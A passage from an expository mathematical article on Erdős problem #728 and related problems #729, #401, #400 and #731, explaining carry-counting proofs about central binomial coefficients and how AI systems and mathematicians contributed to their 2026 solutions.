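Even so, their explicit condition for three primes requires each prime to be at least 10⁹⁴. Bloom and Croot estimate that more careful work could lower this to around 10¹⁵, and they think a threshold below 100 would probably need new ideas. Graham's primes are 3, 5 and 7. Allowing a few carries also does not make the required m much more common. Croot and colleagues calculate that the heuristic condition on the primes stays the same if carries are allowed, as long as their number grows more slowly than log m.

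### What was new in January 2026

After the second January proof, a forum user, KoishiChan, searched for an earlier solution and found none. Sothanaphan gives this search some weight because KoishiChan had often found published solutions to problems that AI systems seemed to have solved first.

Such a search can easily miss earlier work, as has happened with other Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems that the Erdős Problems website listed as open. At one stage they counted nine new solutions by the agent, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts looked further into the literature and the intended meaning of the problems. They also report that GPT-5.2 Pro's "solution" of problem #333 attracted attention on social media, although the literature already contained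 one. They add that problem #397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found a counterexample, later turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

An overlooked solution that names problem #728 is less likely, because by Tao's account the repaired question was only a few months old. It is easier to imagine a more general theorem about C(2m,m) that happens to imply the answer. Feng and colleagues find it "highly plausible" that people had already discovered all the AI solutions not yet located in the literature, perhaps as special cases, and had not thought them worth publishing. That is a guess, and they offer no candidate for #728, but the relation between the 1968 and 2015 theorems shows how it could happen.

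There is less doubt about the method. When forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied on January 11 that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his 2015 argument and adding a lemma, which was the same as the interval lemma. He then did so in a five-page note for the journal *Integers* that also extends the range of k. His speed suggests that the problem was well within an expert's reach, though he had the advantage of already knowing which statement to aim for and that it was true.

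Tao's emphasis changed as this came out. In January he called the solution a milestone and wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, the result was not in the literature, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. He saw it as in line with other recent cases of AI applying existing methods to Erdős problems. In an addendum of March 5, he wrote that the methods were very similar to those of Pomerance's earlier paper, and that Pomerance's new note showed how they also solve #728. He still credited the AI systems with being the first to address the problem explicitly, but noted that this was partly because the original problem was poorly formulated and allowed trivial solutions.

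Barreto, who ran the systems, takes a similar view of the mathematics. In the Google DeepMind study, which he co-wrote, he stresses that the arguments for #728 and three other problems closely follow earlier human ones. Feng and colleagues write that the solution to #728 appears to be inspired by Pomerance's work, but they class it as an "autonomous resolution", their category for new solutions that an AI system found by itself. The two descriptions are compatible because a new solution can use an existing method.

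It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 Pro drew on Pomerance's paper. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution, and the overall plans of the two proofs are similar enough to make this plausible. But the Lean proof is not a copy of the 2015 estimates, since it uses different cut-offs and counts large digits differently. Kummer's theorem and the statistics of digits are also standard tools for C(2m,m), and Erdős and colleagues had used both in the paper that contains the question, so the similarity alone does not show whether the model borrowed the plan or rediscovered it.

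On the present evidence, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved a new theorem by a known method. The new mathematical content is the small observation that the factor k! cancels enough of the block for Pomerance's kind of counting to work at every constant multiple of log n. A specialist might have noticed this in an afternoon if someone had asked them the right question, but nobody seems to have asked it before 2026. Most of those who followed up Pomerance's paper had turned to the harder problem of how often m divides C(2m,m), which Ford and Konyagin settled by proving that the density of such m is about 11.4 per cent. Meanwhile the 1975 question, which had a one-line answer if taken literally, attracted little attention.

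## How large the gap can be

The theorem for problem #728 covers only gaps on the scale of log n because the problem concerns gaps of that size. According to Sothanaphan, Terence Tao pointed out that the same argument works for gaps of exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c > 0. This function grows faster than any fixed power of log n but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

| m | log m | exp(0.8√(log m)) | m^0.01 |
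|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 1.9·10⁵ | 10 |
| 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 4,605 | 3.8·10²³ | 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 23,026 | 5.3·10⁵² | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Even m^0.01 overtakes exp(0.8√(log m)), but only from about m = 10²⁷⁸⁰ onwards.

### Why the argument reaches so far

Let K be the largest gap wanted for m between M and 2M. The primes that need checking are those up to 2K. In each of these bases, m has at least about log M/log K digits. The chance that too few of them produce carries is therefore at most about exp(−γ log M/log K), where the constant γ > 0 depends on how many carries the proof demands. There are fewer than 2K such primes, so the share of m that fail at one or more of them is at most about

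2K·exp(−γ log M/log K) = exp(log 2K − γ log M/log K).

This tends to 0 if (log K)² ≤ c² log M for some constant c < √γ, so K can be as large as exp(c√(log M)).

When K is only a multiple of log M, log K is about log log M, and the exponent is close to −γ log M/log log M. The January proof could therefore have handled a much larger K. Its constants give γ ≈ 0.9·(1/2)/8 ≈ 0.056 at the large primes, which allows any c below about 0.24. In small prime bases, a lower proportion of m's digits are large, but m has so many more digits that these primes do not affect the limit.

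The spike condition also needs adjusting. The January proof bounds the total share of m with a spike by 2K·2^(1−t), where t is the allowance for unusually high powers of p. With t = ⌈10 log log M⌉, this bound is no longer small when K is exp(c√(log M)). Sothanaphan first fixes this by letting t grow like √(log M). t can be this large because m has about √(log M)/c digits even in a base near 2K.

### One m for every gap at once

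Sothanaphan turns the extended argument into a general theorem. There are constants c₁, c₂ > 0 such that almost all m satisfy the following for every k from 0 to exp(c₁√(log m)) and every prime p:

- if p ≤ 2k, then ν_p(C(2m,m)) − ν_p(C(m+k,k)) ≥ c₂ log m/log p;
- if p > 2k, then ν_p(C(2m,m)) − ν_p(C(m+k,k)) ≥ 0.

So C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m) for all these k simultaneously. Success at one gap does not imply success at smaller ones. For m = 6, the gap 5 works but the gap 4 does not. The proof covers every gap up to K because V_p(m,k), the largest valuation in the block, never decreases as the block gets longer. An upper bound on V_p(m,K) therefore also holds for V_p(m,k) at every smaller k, and the carry count κ_p(m) does not depend on k. For p > 2k the forced carries suffice for every m and k, as before.

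For problem #728, this means that a typical even number n = 2m has a solution with b = n/2 for every gap up to exp(c₁√(log m)). Once n is large enough, these gaps include log n, 100 log n and (log n)⁵.

The theorem also gives the margin by which the divisibility holds. For m near 10¹⁰⁰ and k = 1000, C(2m,m) typically has about 166 factors of 2, while C(m+k,k) has at most a dozen or so. This surplus is useful when the quotient lacks some or all of the factors in k!.

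### Half the places carry, even in base 3

The January proof counts only large digits. In base 3, these are a third of all digits, but half the places carry on average. To use this higher rate, Sothanaphan treats the carries as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. The two states are "carry" and "no carry".

For random digits in an odd base p, the carry probabilities worked out earlier form the transition matrix

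| | No carry out | Carry out |
|---|---|---|
| No carry in | (p + 1)/(2p) | (p − 1)/(2p) |
| Carry in | (p − 1)/(2p) | (p + 1)/(2p) |

For p = 3 the entries are 2/3 and 1/3, so carries tend to come in runs. For p = 2 all four entries are 1/2, because a binary digit produces a carry exactly when it is 1.

The chain starts with no carry into the units place, but the effect of this start fades quickly. A carry leaves the last i places exactly when the number formed by those digits is at least p^i/2, which has probability (p^i − 1)/(2p^i). In base 3, the probabilities for the first four places are 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and 40/81, already close to 1/2.

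To bound the chance of unusually few carries, Sothanaphan gives each string of L digits the weight e^(λS), where S is its number of carries and λ is negative. Multiplying the "carry out" column of the matrix by e^λ builds these weights into the chain, and the average weight then grows like the L-th power of the adjusted matrix's largest eigenvalue. As p grows, this eigenvalue tends to (1 + e^λ)/2, the value for tosses of a fair coin. With the best choice of λ, the chance of at most (1 − δ)L/2 carries is at most about e^(−I(δ)L) for large p, where

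I(δ) = ½[(1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + (1 + δ) log(1 + δ)].

This I(δ) replaces γ in the earlier calculation if the proof counts nearly all the digits of m instead of nine tenths of them. The permitted constants are then those below √I(δ).

| Carries required, as a share of the expected number | I(δ) | √I(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.131 | 0.36 |
| 1/10 | 0.495 | 0.70 |
| 1/100 | 0.662 | 0.81 |
| tending to 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.833 |

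Requiring fewer carries allows larger gaps but leaves a smaller surplus. When M is large, a hundredth of the expected number of carries is still enough, because the expected number grows like √(log M) at the largest primes, while Sothanaphan's refined proof needs an allowance of only ⌈log log M⌉ for spikes.

### Where √(log 2) comes from

The limit √(log 2) has a simple explanation. If doubling m produces no carry in the last L places, the chain has stayed in the "no carry" state L times, which has probability ((p + 1)/(2p))^L. For the large primes that matter here, this is close to 2^(−L). A number near M has about log M/log K digits in a base near K, and there are at most about K primes to consider. The expected number of primes at which m has no carries is thus roughly K·2^(−log M/log K). Setting this equal to 1 gives

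log K = log 2·log M/log K, so K = exp(√(log 2)·√(log M)).

For M = 10¹⁰⁰ the change is quite abrupt.

| K | Digits of M in base K | Chance of no carry | K times this chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 25 | 3.0·10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 |
| 10⁵ | 20 | 9.5·10⁻⁷ | 0.095 |
| 10⁶ | 16.7 | 9.6·10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 10⁷ | 14.3 | 5.0·10⁻⁵ | 500 |

The last column reaches 1 at K ≈ 306,000. It is an overestimate, because only about 1 in log K of the numbers near K are prime, but correcting for this would change K much less than the exponential term does.

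Pomerance reached the same limit independently in his 2026 note. He proved that, for almost all m, C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m) for all k ≤ exp(0.8√(log m)), and remarked that any constant below √(log 2) can replace 0.8. He counts only the base-p digits of m that are at least p/2, which is enough because the critical primes p are large and almost half of the digits are that size.

Pomerance's proof follows his 2015 one with a sharper estimate. Let D be the number of base-p digits of x. The share of m up to x for which C(2m,m) has at most D/log D factors of p is at most about x^(−(2/3)/log p). For m with no large base-p digits, the constant would be log 2 ≈ 0.693 instead of 2/3. The smaller constant allows for m with a few large digits. Summed over primes up to 2K, where K = exp(c√(log x)), the share of failures tends to zero as long as c² < 2/3. Pomerance's c = 0.8 satisfies this, since 0.8²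 = 0.64.

High powers of p do not obstruct his argument, because few m have a block containing a multiple of a power above p^(D/log D). The share of such m is at most about K²·x^(−1/(1+log log x)). This bound tends to 0 because K² is only exp(1.6√(log x)), while the other factor is exp(−log x/(1 + log log x)).

### The product without k!

The gap is much more limited if the whole product (m+1)…(m+k) must divide C(2m,m). Pomerance proved that, for any η below 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721 and almost all m, this holds for every k ≤ η log m. It is enough to check the largest such k, because each shorter product divides the longest one.

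By the interval lemma, the product has at most ν_p(k!) + V_p(m,k) factors of p. The first term is at most k/(p − 1) and the second is usually of order log k/log p, which is negligible here for small p. On the other side, C(2m,m) has about log m/(2 log p) factors of p. The prime p therefore allows k up to about

(p − 1)/(2 log p)·log m.

The prime 2 sets the limit because its coefficient is the smallest. The coefficient is 0.721 for p = 2, 0.910 for p = 3, 1.243 for p = 5 and 1.542 for p = 7, and it keeps increasing for larger primes.

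At p = 3, though, counting large digits is not good enough. If only a third of the places carried, the coefficient for p = 3 would be 0.607, below the limit at 2, and the theorem would stop there. Pomerance gets around this by taking the base-3 digits three at a time, that is, by writing m in base 27. Even if no carry enters a group of three, it produces on average

1/3 + 4/9 + 13/27 = 34/27

carries, or about 0.42 per place. This raises the coefficient to 0.764, which is enough. Groups of two would give 7/18 per place and a coefficient of 0.708, just too small. With Sothanaphan's Markov chain there is no need to choose a group size, since it gives half the places directly.

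The constant 1/log 4 = 1/(2 log 2) is the best possible for almost all m, by the earlier comparison at the prime 2. The product is a multiple of k!, so it has at least k − s_2(k) factors of 2, while C(2m,m) has only s_2(m), which is about (log_2 m)/2 for almost all m. If k = ⌊c log m⌋ with c above 1/log 4, then s_2(k) is too small to make up the difference between k and s_2(m), so the divisibility fails for almost all m.

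For m near 10¹⁰⁰, the limit is k ≈ 166. If k = 200, m would need at least 197 ones among its roughly 333 binary digits, because 200! has 197 factors of 2. A typical m has about 167 ones, with a standard deviation of 9, so fewer than one m in a thousand has at least 197.

This limit applies to the triple with b = m, and other choices of a and b give larger gaps. *Problem #400* concerns the largest gap for which a!b! divides n!, without the factor k!. *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* constructs a gap of (3/log 12 − ε) log n, or about 1.207 log n, for almost all n. The construction takes a just below a multiple of a high power of 2, and b just below a multiple of a high power of 3. If a = 2^r·t − 1, the binary expansion of a ends in r ones, and if b = 3^s·u − 1, the base-3 expansion of b ends in s twos. These runs of maximal digits raise the digit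 sums where they were too low.

This improvement is limited because n + k + 2 has to equal 2^r·t + 3^s·u. Guaranteeing this with positive t and u requires 2^r·3^s to be smaller than about n, so a higher power of 2 limits the power of 3. The best choice of r and s raises the coefficients for 2 and 3 from 0.721 and 0.910 to the common value 3/log 12 ≈ 1.207. That is still below 1.243, the coefficient for p = 5, so the larger primes need no similar adjustment.

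The same paper proves that the gap is at most log_2 n + log_2 log n + O(1) for every n, where O(1) is a bounded error. The main term is about 1.443 log n, half of what the simple form of Erdős's 1968 argument gives. For almost all n, the largest gap without k! therefore lies between about 1.207 log n and 1.443 log n, and its exact growth rate is an open question.

### Whether √(log 2) is the true limit

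For the version with k!, both January arguments stop at √(log 2), and neither Sothanaphan nor Pomerance could prove that it is the true limit. Sothanaphan gives a heuristic reason to think so. Let K = exp(c√(log M)) with c > √(log 2), and consider the primes slightly above K. If doubling m produces no carry in base p, then p does not divide C(2m,m). If the last digit of m is also at least p − K, then the block m+1, …, m+K contains a multiple of p, and p divides C(m+K,K). The expected number of such primes is about

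exp((c − log 2/c)√(log M))

divided by a multiple of √(log M). It tends to infinity exactly when c is above √(log 2).

A large expected number of carry-free primes does not prove that almost every m has one, because these primes could be concentrated on a small set of m, with the rest having none. Ruling this out requires some control over the digits of m in different bases at once, which the union bound did not need.

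A result of June 2026 supplies that control. *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity* (2026) determines the size of the least positive integer A(m) that does not divide C(2m,m). For almost all m,

log A(m) = √(log 2·log m) + ¼ log log m + an error that grows as slowly as one likes.

The term ¼ log log m comes from counting about K/log K primes instead of K. In the 1975 paper, Erdős and colleagues stated without proof that A(m) is between exp((log m)^(1/2−ε)) and exp((log m)^(1/2+ε)) for almost all m, so they already knew the general form of the answer. The 2026 proof has a Lean formalization.

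The proof counts the primes p in a narrow range for which m has only small digits in base p, and compares the variance of this count with its mean. To estimate the variance, it replaces the exact digit conditions with smooth functions and expands them in Fourier series. The frequencies from different primes are far enough apart that the variance is at most a constant times the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of m with no such prime is at most a constant divided by the mean. This bound tends to 0 once K is somewhat above the critical size.

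Problem #731 is about divisors of C(2m,m), but its answer also applies to gaps, by a short argument. Suppose a prime p divides neither C(2m,m) nor m, and let k = p − r, where r is the remainder of m modulo p. Then m + k is a multiple of p and k is smaller than p, so k! has no factor of p and p divides C(m+k,k). Hence C(m+k,k) does not divide C(2m,m). For m = 6 and p = 5, the remainder is 1 and k = 4, which is the failure found earlier.

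For almost all m, the June theorem gives such a prime p below exp(c√(log m)) for any c > √(log 2). We can also assume that p does not divide m, because the primes in question lie in a narrow range and the sum of their reciprocals tends to 0. So for almost all m, the divisibility fails at some k ≤ exp(c√(log m)). Together with the January theorems, this proves that √(log 2) is the exact constant if the divisibility must hold for every gap up to K.

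The transition is gradual on a finer scale. If K is smaller than the critical size by a factor of e^z, the chance that some integer up to K fails to divide C(2m,m) is of order e^(−2z). Making K ten times smaller therefore makes failure about a hundred times rarer, as in the table for M = 10¹⁰⁰.

For a gap chosen in advance, such as k = ⌊exp(√(log m))⌋, the evidence is weaker. The June theorem shows that some smaller gap fails, but the chosen gap might still work, as the gap 5 does for m = 6. Sothanaphan's heuristic predicts that the chosen gap fails for almost all m, but this is unproved.

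Before the June result, the best upper limit for almost all m was a simple one from Pomerance's note, that K must be smaller than m^ε for every fixed ε > 0. Fix a number d, take a large prime p and consider the integers

m = p^d + c_(d−1)·p^(d−1) + … + c₁·p + c₀

with every c_i less than p/2. Doubling such an m in base p produces no carry, so p does not divide C(2m,m). There are more than (p/2)^d choices, all below 2p^d, so these m make up at least about 1/2^(d+1) of the integers up to 2p^d. That share doesn't shrink as p grows.

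Pomerance then takes k = p, but this does not quite work because k! contains a factor of p that cancels the one in the block. For instance, when m = 6 and p = 5, C(11,5) = 462 divides C(12,6) = 924. Taking k = p − 1 fixes the argument. This requires c₀ ≠ 0, which excludes only a tiny proportion of the m. Since p is less than m^(1/d), divisibility fails at some gap below m^(1/d) for a fixed share of m. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1, a similar count with primes a little larger than k shows that divisibility also fails at the single gap k = ⌊m^ε⌋ for a positive share of m.

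### The largest gap for infinitely many triples

The 1975 question requires much less than divisibility for almost all m. Infinitely many triples would be enough, however rare, and a and b need not be close to n/2. None of the upper limits above applies to this version.

Some limit does exist if a and b are at most (1 − ε)n, the condition that excludes the trivial solutions. In that case the gap cannot be a fixed proportion of n for infinitely many triples. For a prime p above √n, the exponent of p in n!k!/(a!b!) is

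⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊k/p⌋ − ⌊a/p⌋ − ⌊b/p⌋.

Let x = n/p, with the ratios a/n, b/n and k/n fixed. Because a + b = n + k, the expression equals {a/p} + {b/p} − {n/p} − {k/p}, where {y} is the fractional part of y. Each fractional part averages 1/2 as x varies, so the expression averages 0. When x is just above 1, only ⌊n/p⌋ is nonzero and the expression is 1, so it must be negative for some other range of x. A prime p with x in that range divides the denominator more often than the numerator.

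If k stays above a fixed proportion of n, the possible ratios a/n, b/n and k/n form a closed and bounded set. One can then choose ranges of x that do not become too narrow or too far out, and the prime number theorem guarantees a suitable p for all large n. For a = b = 3n/4 and k = n/2, any prime between n/2 and 3n/4 works, since it divides a!, b! and n! once each and does not divide k!. For n = 8, the prime is 5, and 8!·4!/(6!·6!) = 28/15.

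The ratio k/n must tend to 0 along any infinite sequence of triples that satisfies the cap. The January theorems give infinitely many triples with gaps up to exp(c√(log n)) for every c below √(log 2), so the two bounds are still very far apart.

A rough calculation suggests that the largest possible gap is near the lower end. Suppose that different primes obstruct a given triple independently, and let λ be the expected number that do. Then the probability that none do is about e^(−λ). There are at most about M³ triples with n near M, so every triple should be obstructed once λ is well above 3 log M. For gaps of exp(c√(log M)) with c > √(log 2), λ is far larger than that. Moving a and b away from n/2 makes little difference, because adding two random numbers in base p avoids carries about as rarely as doubling one.

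This calculation treats a, b and n as random, so it misses solutions that come from an identity. It would also predict no solutions with b = n − 1 and a equal to a large divisor of n, although there are infinitely many. The cap removes that family, but nobody has shown that it removes every such family.

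## Companion questions answered by the same argument

In the 1975 paper, the question that became problem #728 directly follows the one that is now Erdős problem #729. Erdős and colleagues had just recalled that n!/(a!b!) cannot be an integer when a+b exceeds n by more than a certain constant times log n, and they thought this might be "due only to the small primes". The suspicion is natural because the proof of Erdős's bound uses only the prime 2.

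The precise question is whether, for each constant C > 0, there is a bound P depending only on C such that, for infinitely many n, some a and b satisfy a+b > n + C log n and no prime above P divides the denominator of n!/(a!b!) in lowest terms. For example, 12!/(9!·6!) = 11/6, and the only primes dividing its denominator are 2 and 3. Below, the "exempt" primes are those up to P.

The trivial solutions of #728 do not work here because they depend on the factor k!. With a = b = n, the quotient n!/(a!b!) is 1/n!, and every prime up to n divides its denominator.

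### Deriving the answer to #729

Take n = 2m, a = m + k and b = m once more. Then

n!/(a!b!) = [C(2m,m)/C(m+k,k)] · 1/k!.

By Sothanaphan's general theorem, for almost all m the expression in brackets is an integer with at least c₂ log m/log p factors of every prime p ≤ 2k, where c₂ is a positive constant. The factorial k! has at most k/(p−1) factors of p. Let k = ⌊c log m⌋, with c slightly above C to allow for the difference between log m and log n. The prime p then cancels from the denominator if

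c₂ log m/log p ≥ c log m/(p−1), that is, if (p−1)/log p ≥ c/c₂.

The condition no longer depends on the size of m. Since (p−1)/log p grows without bound, the condition holds for all primes beyond a threshold that depends only on C. Primes above 2k do not divide k!, so they are not an obstacle either. The answer to #729 is therefore yes.

Sothanaphan does not calculate P, but the sharper form of the theorem allows any c₂ below 1/2, so the condition becomes (p−1)/(2 log p) > C. The middle column of the table gives the largest prime that fails this condition.

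| C | P from this construction | Least P that could possibly work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no limit from this argument |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 10 | 89 | 37 |
| 100 | 1453 | 647 |

For this choice of a and b, the middle column can't be improved for typical m. This follows from the same comparison of k! with C(2m,m) that gave the earlier limit at the prime 2.

The same triples solve #728, where the additional k! in the numerator cancels the 1/k!. In the earlier example with m near 10¹⁰⁰ and k = 2302, the denominator of n!/(a!b!) typically contains more than 2,100 factors of 2. These factors can remain in the denominator in #729, but #728 requires an integer, and the additional k! cancels them.

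### The exempt primes must increase with C

The last column of the table comes from a different way of writing the quotient. Let d = n − a, so that b = d + k. Then

n!/(a!b!) = C(n,a)/((d+1)(d+2)…(d+k)).

Let q be the first prime above P, which must not divide the denominator. By Kummer's theorem, C(n,a) has at most log n/log q factors of q. The k consecutive integers below it have at least as many as k!, which is about k/(q−1). So k can be at most about

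((q−1)/log q)·log n.

This assumes that a and b are at most n. If a were larger than n, the quotient would be 1 divided by b!(n+1)(n+2)…a. For q not to divide that product, b and a−n must both be less than q. The gap would then be less than 2q, which is too small once n is large.

So for any fixed list of exempt primes, such as the first hundred, the gap is still limited to a multiple of log n, but with a larger constant. Exempting enough small primes makes the constant as large as one likes, and in that sense the small primes are responsible for the limit.

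### Almost every n, but not every large n

Erdős and colleagues asked for infinitely many n and added in a parenthesis "all n > n₀(k,c)?", where their k is the bound called P here. The construction gives only even n, and almost all of them. For odd n = 2m+1, we can keep the a and b used for 2m. The gap falls by 1, and n! gains the factor 2m+1, which can only remove primes from the denominator. So almost every n has suitable a and b.

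The stronger wish fails, however. *Problem #401* credits Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT, with a counterexample to the corresponding statement for that problem, and it settles the parenthesis too. Take n = q^j − 1, where q is again the first prime above P. All the base-q digits of n are q − 1, so a and n − a add up to n without a carry, and C(n,a) has no factor of q. In the formula above, none of the k consecutive integers can then be a multiple of q, which means that k is at most q − 1. (If a is larger than n, then q^j = n + 1 is one of the factors in the denominator, and q fails at once.)

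For example, if C = 10 and P = 89, then q = 97. For n = 97³ − 1 = 912,672, the gap is at most 96, while 10 log n is about 137. The shortfall grows with j. The same happens for every C > 0 and every P, so no choice of exempt primes works for all large n.

These values of n are not an obvious problem for #728. With k! in the numerator, the quotient is C(n,a)/C(d+k,k), and for the prime q we only need d and k to add without a carry in base q.

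### Problem #401

In their 1980 book Erdős and Graham returned to the question with the order reversed: first fix the exempt primes, then ask how large the gap can be. Let p_r be the r-th prime. Problem #401 asks whether there is a function f(r), tending to infinity with r, such that for infinitely many n there are a and b with a+b > n + f(r) log n and

a!b! divides n!·2ⁿ·3ⁿ·5ⁿ…p_rⁿ.

The first r primes are now only partly exempt. For each such prime p, a!b! may have at most n more factors of p than n! has.

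Sothanaphan checks this extra condition with Legendre's formula, which shows that the excess is at most a constant times log m, whereas n is 2m. The condition also follows from #728 itself. Since a!b! divides n!k! for these triples, the excess at p is at most the number of factors of p in k!, which is less than k. For m near 10¹⁰⁰ and k = 2302, the excess at the prime 2 is at most 2294, while the problem allows about 2·10¹⁰⁰. Allowing a suitable multiple of log n would have been enough.

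The triples for #729 therefore solve #401 as well. The condition (p−1)/(2 log p) > C has to hold from the prime p_{r+1} onwards, so f(r) can be any number below

(p_{r+1} − 1)/(2 log p_{r+1}).

Exempting the 24 primes up to 89 allows a gap of 10.4 log n, and exempting the first hundred primes allows 43 log n. By the prime number theorem, this f(r) grows like r/2, while the upper limit from the previous argument, (p_{r+1} − 1)/log p_{r+1}, grows like r. The construction is therefore within a factor of about two of the best possible when r is large.

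### Who solved #729 and #401

Sothanaphan dates the solution of #729 to January 10, 2026 and the solution of #401 to January 11, both within a week of the second proof of #728, and describes both as autonomous work by AI. *Problem #729*, a copy on primereboot.pages.dev of the Erdős Problems website's page, credits Barreto and a forum user called Leeham, who used ChatGPT and Aristotle to modify the argument for #728. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* names the model as GPT-5.2. For #401, the Erdős Problems website credits the same two people, using ChatGPT, with "essentially the same construction".

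The website could thus mark three problems as solved in about a week, but the solutions share one mathematical idea. Once the carries of m exceed what C(m+k,k) requires by a fixed proportion, #729 takes a few lines to prove, and #401 takes a few more. The companion problems are evidence that the argument is stronger than #728 requires, since #728 uses only the fact that the surplus is not negative.

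### Problem #400: the largest gap with no exempt primes

When r = 0, no prime is exempt, and the formula for f gives 1/(2 log 2), the earlier constant for b = m. The better constant described above comes from *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400*, a paper of June 22, 2026 by Eric Li of Trinity College, Cambridge. Li takes any fixed number h ≥ 2 of factorials a₁!, …, a_h! whose product divides n! and asks how far a₁ + … + a_h can exceed n. In problem #400, Erdős and Graham asked whether, for almost all n, the largest excess is close to some constant times log n, and whether its average behaves in the same way.

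For two factorials, Li's results give the bounds stated earlier, a lower bound of about 1.207 log n for almost all n and an upper bound of about 1.443 log n for every large n. With h factorials, both coefficients are multiplied by h − 1, and the average excess lies between the same limits. These bounds narrow the range but don't answer the question, because nobody has shown that a single constant exists. The lower bound cannot hold for every large n, because with two factorials and n = 2^j − 1, the argument with q = 2 shows that the gap is at most 1.

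The proof starts from the same digit sums and carries as #728, but the counting is harder. In #728 one number m runs through a whole interval, so its last digits in any base take all values equally often. Li instead uses numbers such as 3^s·u − 1, chosen for their long run of 2s in base 3, and also needs to control their binary digits. These numbers are sparse, so counting remainders controls only as many of the last binary digits as the range of u allows, which can be well under half of all the digits when 3^s is large. For the fixed small primes, Li relies on a result of Drmota and Spiegelhofer about digits in different bases, which rests on the Subspace Theorem, a deep theorem about approximation by rational numbers. The proof therefore gives no explicit size of n from which exceptions become rare.

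The forum user SamKorsky independently announced the same lower bound between June 16 and 20. Li used ChatGPT for ideas and for exploring and refining the proof.

### Problem #731: the least number that does not divide C(2m,m)

The 1975 paper ends with a table of A(m), the least positive integer that does not divide C(2m,m), for m up to 100. The values vary irregularly. For m = 16, 17 and 18, they are 4, 7 and 8. Erdős and colleagues wrote that "an asymptotic formula seems hard". Problem #731 is the question of whether some "reasonable" function f satisfies A(m)/f(m) → 1 for almost all m.

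Li's second paper, *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity*, dated June 27, answers no for a broad class of functions. The estimate of log A(m) given earlier corresponds to the scale

F(m) = √2·(log 2)^(1/4)·(log m)^(1/4)·exp(√(log 2·log m)),

which is about 1.5 million for m near 10¹⁰⁰. But A(m)/F(m) does not settle down to 1 or to any other value. There are fixed numbers α < β such that, between any large X and 2X, a fixed positive share of m have A(m) ≤ αF(m) and at least three quarters have A(m) > βF(m). A function that is nearly constant between X and 2X, in the sense that its values there differ by a factor tending to 1, cannot follow both groups. Li calls such functions dyadically regular, and they include the usual formulas built from powers of logarithms and exponentials of √(log m).

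Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because f = A satisfies the question as worded. As with #728, the answer depends on how one interprets an informal question, though the interpretation here seems hard to object to.

In April 2026 Zeraoulia Rafik had posted a heuristic on the problem's forum page that predicts a specific distribution for the spread. If the primes behaved independently, the share of m with A(m) > xF(m) would tend to e^(−x²) for each fixed x > 0. About 22 per cent of m would then have A(m) below half of F(m), and about 37 per cent would have A(m) above F(m). Li's theorem confirms the scale and shows that the spread persists, but it does not confirm this distribution.

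Half of Li's argument is close to the counting in #728. It adds up carry probabilities to show that C(2m,m) rarely lacks a prime far below F(m). The other half shows that missing primes occur as often as predicted. This requires the variance estimate described earlier, which has no counterpart in the January proof.

The division of labour was also different. Li writes that the ideas and strategic decisions were his own, and that language models, mainly ChatGPT, contributed substantially to the technical lemmas and calculations. He produced the Lean formalization with Aristotle. It proves the order of magnitude and the non-existence of a dyadically regular f without unproved assumptions, and it includes a proof of the form of the prime number theorem that the argument uses.
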